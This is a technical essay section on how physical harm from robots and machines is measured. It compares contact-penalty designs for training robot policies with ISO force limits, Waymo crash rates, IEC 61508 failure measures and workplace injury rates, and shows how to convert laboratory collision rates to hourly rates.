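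The limits in ISO/TS 15066 may still change. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call most of them preliminary because they come from unverified data in earlier literature. A successor document on biomechanical thresholds has been in preparation since June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

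None of these limits adds up force over time. Under the proposed jaw limits, a 45 N push passes the force test whether it lasts one second or ten minutes, although its impulse grows from 45 to 27,000 N·s. A 60 N push fails once it lasts longer than 0.5 s, and holding it longer doesn't change the result. The standards therefore support a lower force limit for sustained contact, but not a penalty proportional to contact time or impulse.

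### When duration is a poor guide to damage

Some harm grows with contact time. A hot pan transfers more heat to a plastic lid the longer they touch. A soft package under a steady load can keep deforming, and a gripper sliding along a painted surface can scratch more of it every second.

If an object behaves like a spring, a constant force compresses it once and then does no further work. Holding a 60 N press for ten seconds instead of two multiplies the impulse by five but stores no more energy in the object. Whether the longer press does more damage depends on the material.

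Brief impacts are a bigger problem for duration weighting. Zanella and colleagues model a collision as two masses with a spring between them. If the masses are m₁ and m₂, the spring's stiffness is k and the approach speed is v, the peak force is

F = v√(kμ), where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

If the objects bounce apart without losing energy, the contact lasts π√(μ/k) and its impulse is 2μv. Stiffness appears in the first two formulas but not in the impulse. The table gives the results for a robot with an effective mass of 3 kg that hits a free 1 kg object at 1 m/s.

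| | Soft contact, k = 10,000 N/m | Hard contact, k = 1,000,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 87 N | 866 N |
| Contact time | 27 ms | 2.7 ms |
| Impulse | 1.5 N·s | 1.5 N·s |

The hard contact has ten times the peak force and is far more likely to break a cup. Weighting by impulse still gives both contacts the same harm score, and weighting by contact time gives the hard one only a tenth of the other's score.

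Weighting by impulse can also reverse the ranking. A blow that averages 300 N for 0.01 s has an impulse of 3 N·s, while a cable sleeve that brushes a cup with 2 N for 10 s has an impulse of 20 N·s. Training a policy with either duration-weighted penalty would favor the blow.

### A charge per contact plus a charge per second

One reply is to charge for both the start of a contact and its duration:

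cost = a × N + b × τ

The total penalty is aN + bτ, where N is the number of contact events, τ is the total contact time in seconds, a is the penalty per contact and b is the penalty per second. Every detected contact adds at least a, however short, and the penalty grows for as long as the contact lasts. In training, the first step of a contact adds a plus b times the step's length, and each later step adds only b times its length.

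The ratio a/b is how long a contact must last before its duration counts as much as its start. Suppose a robot can move a box out of its way with five taps of 0.05 s each or by leaning on it once for 2 s. The taps count as 5a + 0.25b and the lean as a + 2b.

| Charge per contact (a) | Charge per second (b) | a/b | Five taps | One lean | Cheaper behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 s | 0.75 | 2.1 | Taps |
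| 1 | 4 | 0.25 s | 6 | 9 | Taps |
| 1 | 1 | 1 s | 5.25 | 3 | Lean |

Tapping and leaning receive the same penalty when a/b is about 0.44 s. The robot should tap at lower ratios and lean at higher ones. An engineer would choose a low ratio to avoid crushing the box, or a high one to avoid repeated knocks.

As with a pure event penalty, a high a/b ratio can discourage the robot from letting go. Staying in contact brings a smaller penalty if the robot expects to touch the object again within a/b seconds. Merging contacts with the same object that are less than a/b seconds apart removes this incentive, because a short release then reduces contact time without adding a new event.

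The combined penalty still doesn't solve the problem of the cup. The blow and the brush are one contact each, so both receive a, and the brush always gets the larger penalty because it lasts longer. The penalty per contact has to depend on force as well. Suppose it is 1 for a contact whose peak force is above a chosen limit and 0.1 for a gentler one. With b = 0.05, the penalty is about 1 for the blow and 0.6 for the 10-second brush. With b = 0.2, it is still about 1 for the blow but 2.1 for the brush. The blow gets the larger penalty only if b is below about 0.09.

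ISO's draft technical report *Safety of machinery* (2025) sets limits on the force of contact with people, for body parts up to and including the shoulders. The limits depend on the type of contact and how often the same person may experience it.

| Type of contact | Any frequency | At most once a day per person |
|---|---|---|
| Brief impact | 44 N | 120 N |
| Sustained contact | 22 N | 43 N |

Under these limits, a machine could bump a worker's arm with 30 N any number of times a day, but could press on it with that force only once. The limits are pass-or-fail, so they don't provide values for a and b. They cover pain and slight injury in adults, not broken cups. ISO has not published the report, and the final draft has gone back to the committee.

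## How harm is counted for machines in use

Safety records for cars, factories and workplaces divide harm by a measure of use, such as miles driven, hours of operation or the number of times a safety device had to act. ISO's draft limits allow harder contact if it happens to the same person at most once a day. Checking this limit requires a record of real operating time, which test episodes don't provide.

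### Crashes per million miles

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, the rates per million miles were:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
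| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The rows overlap, since one crash can both deploy an airbag and injure someone. The last row includes only about 3 crashes for Waymo's cars, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.002 to 0.03 crashes per million miles, and even its upper end is far below the human rate.

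The human rates come from police records of crashes on non-freeway streets and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so using a single average for all cities would make a Phoenix fleet look too safe and a San Francisco fleet too dangerous. The weighting doesn't account for time of day, although human crash rates are generally higher late at night.

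The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up almost half of its injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show whether the Waymo car hit the other vehicle or was hit by it.

Each crash counts as one event, however long the contact lasts. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, defines a crash in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence. A crash that injures three people therefore counts once, much as an episode with three collisions counts once under a per-episode flag.

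Even with an agreed definition, analysts can count either crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so Waymo compares it with the second figure. Using the first would make a fleet whose vehicles crash at the average rate look almost twice as dangerous as average.

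### Crashes that nobody reports

Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, while companies with driverless cars have to report many of them. To allow for this, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, examined reports from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

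Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If the 22% share also holds for Waymo's driverless crashes, its unfiltered rate would be about 5.8 per million miles, and its cars would appear to crash more often than human drivers instead of 68% less often.

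Many reported crashes are very light. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Robot benchmarks that count every touch similarly mix trivial and serious contacts, but few have comparable data on people doing the same task.

Correcting for unreported human crashes adds uncertainty. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo gives two figures for crashes with only property damage, 60% and 69.7%, and about 32% for injury crashes. It raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the missing 32%, but doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries. If that correction means dividing the police count by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's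 injury crash rate is lower than the human rate with or without the correction.

Reporting rules also change. Until 2025, it counted as a crash if a driverless car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report a crash in which another vehicle hits theirs and causes $1,000 or less in damage, unless it meets one of NHTSA's criteria for more serious crashes, such as an airbag deployment. A drop in total reports after that date could come from the new rule.

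A crash count can be misleading without mileage. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its rate per mile fell. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

The crash rate also depends on which miles are counted. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. Dividing the same crashes by passenger miles alone would nearly double the rate. Miles driven are the right exposure for comparing how safely two drivers handle a road, but a city that wants to know how much harm each ride brings should also count the empty miles needed to provide it.

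### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Factories use a different kind of rate for the devices that protect people from machines. A light curtain, for example, stops a robot when someone reaches into its workspace. Each occasion on which the device has to act is a demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define two measures:

- **Probability of failure on demand (PFD):** the average probability that the safety function can't do its job when a demand occurs.
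- **Dangerous failures per hour (PFH):** the average frequency with which the function fails in a way that removes the protection.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses the probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) for safety functions that are needed about once a year or less. A fault in such a function can stay hidden for months, but it causes harm only if the function is needed before someone finds the fault. The expected number of hazardous events per year is the number of demands per year times the PFD. For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard uses the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH), because almost any failure can lead directly to a hazard. The PFH is an upper limit on the number of hazardous events per hour.

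Both measures correspond to safety integrity levels (SIL), which set how reliable a function has to be. The machinery standard ISO 13849 has its own performance levels (PL), from a to e, based on failures per hour.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Machinery level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | PL b or c |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | PL d |
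| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | PL e |

The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so they allow roughly the same number of hazardous events at one demand a year. They diverge at higher demand rates, as *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) shows with an example.

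In one example, a sensor has to open a valve when gas pressure gets too high, with a mechanical device as backup. The sensor and valve are allowed to fail when needed at most 0.01 times a year. This limits the probability of failure on demand (PFD) to 0.005 with 2 demands a year, which is safety integrity level (SIL) 2, and to 0.0005 with 20 demands, which is SIL 3. Measured per hour, however, the same limit is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ failures, which is only SIL 1 at any demand rate. The industry's standard, IEC 61511, permits either measure for frequent demands and doesn't explain how to choose.

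The lower SIL isn't necessarily easier to meet. The equipment in the example has 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ undetected dangerous failures per hour, almost four times the hourly limit, and more frequent testing doesn't change that figure. Testing does improve the per-demand figure, because it can find a fault before anyone needs the device. Under that measure, the same equipment is acceptable at 2 demands a year if someone tests it every 2,439 hours (about three months), and at 20 demands a year if someone tests it about every ten days.

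Machinery standards count dangerous failures per hour because people and machines usually trigger safety functions often. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 accepts safety functions at performance level (PL) d with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. That is less than one failure in about 258 years of continuous operation, or up to four a year in a fleet of 1,000 robots. Small, slow robots that can exert no more than 50 N need only PL b, which allows up to one failure in about 11 years.

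An hourly rate can depend on an assumption about how people use the machine. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine safety*, calculates the reliability of a door switch and a contactor that cut the power to a saw. Both wear out with use. If the operator opens the door once a day, the mean time to a dangerous failure is about 49,800 years. If the operator opens it every minute for 16 hours a day, the mean time falls to 52 years.

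Engineers calculate these rates from the failure rates of components, not from counts of collisions. A failed light curtain harms nobody if no one reaches past it, and a robot running a learned policy can knock over a glass while every safety function works correctly.

### Injury cases and days lost

Employers do count harm after it happens, often in two ways. In the United States, the usual injury rate is

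cases per 200,000 hours = injury cases × 200,000 / hours worked

The constant is the number of hours 100 people work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A second rate uses the number of days that injured people miss instead of the number of cases.

Suppose the workers in each of two warehouses work a total of 400,000 hours in a year. The first warehouse has eight injuries that each keep a worker off work for one day, and the second has two that each keep a worker off work for 60 days.

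| | First warehouse | Second warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per 200,000 hours | 4 | 1 |
| Days lost per 200,000 hours | 4 | 60 |
| Days lost per case | 1 | 60 |

The first warehouse has four times as many injuries as the second, but the second loses 15 times as many days. Total days lost equal the number of injuries times the mean days lost per injury, just as a robot's step count equals its event count times the mean event length. But days lost measure recovery time rather than contact time. A press that crushes a hand in a tenth of a second can keep a worker off the job for months, so days lost reflect severity much better than contact time does.

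An employer can reduce days lost by offering lighter duties, even if the injuries are just as bad. US rules also let employers stop counting at 180 days per case, so the record may not distinguish a six-month absence from a permanent one. Neither rate includes most minor contacts, because injuries that need only first aid generally don't count as cases. Both rates could stay at zero even if a robot arm lightly bumped a worker 20 times a shift.

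### Converting an episode rate to an hourly rate

A laboratory result needs to be converted before it can be compared with these records. Suppose a robot has a collision in 1% of its 30-second episodes. An hour of continuous operation contains 120 episodes, so an average of 1.2 of them include a collision. An episode can include more than one collision, so the robot averages at least 1.2 collisions per hour. The constant-rate formula gives 1.21.

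The conversion assumes that the robot works without pauses and that its tasks on site are like those in the test. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|
| Episodes run back to back, with one collision in each flagged episode | 1.2 |
| Each flagged episode has three collisions | 3.6 |
| Every episode needs a 30-second reset | 0.6 |
| The robot is idle three quarters of the time | 0.3 |
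| Half of the tasks are hard, instead of a fifth | 2.6 |

In the last row, the robot is assumed to collide in 0.2% of easy episodes and 4.2% of hard ones. The overall rate is the original 1% when one task in five is hard, and 2.2% when half are.

Resets can affect the number of collisions as well as the elapsed time. In a laboratory, someone usually puts the objects back after each attempt, but in continuous use, a cup that the robot knocks over may stay in its way and cause another collision. The true rate could therefore be higher than the converted one.

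Two rates per hour can still count different levels of harm. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be about 1.3 per 100,000 hours. The robot's rate of 1.2 collisions per hour is about 90,000 times higher, but it includes every touch that the test defines as a collision. A fair comparison would need either a count of injuries caused by the robot or a count of every contact by the cars, including light ones.

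Short tests also can't establish very low hourly rates. If a robot completes 300 episodes of 30 seconds without a collision, it has operated for only 2.5 hours, and its true rate could still be as high as 1.2 collisions per hour at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one collision per million hours would take about 3 million hours without a collision.

Small fleets have the same problem with severe accidents. Ten robots that each work 2,000 hours a year accumulate 20,000 hours. If they cause a serious injury once in 100,000 hours on average, the chance of a year without one is 82%. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 300,000 hours without a serious injury, or 15 years for this fleet. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are still too few for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so it doesn't report a separate rate for them.
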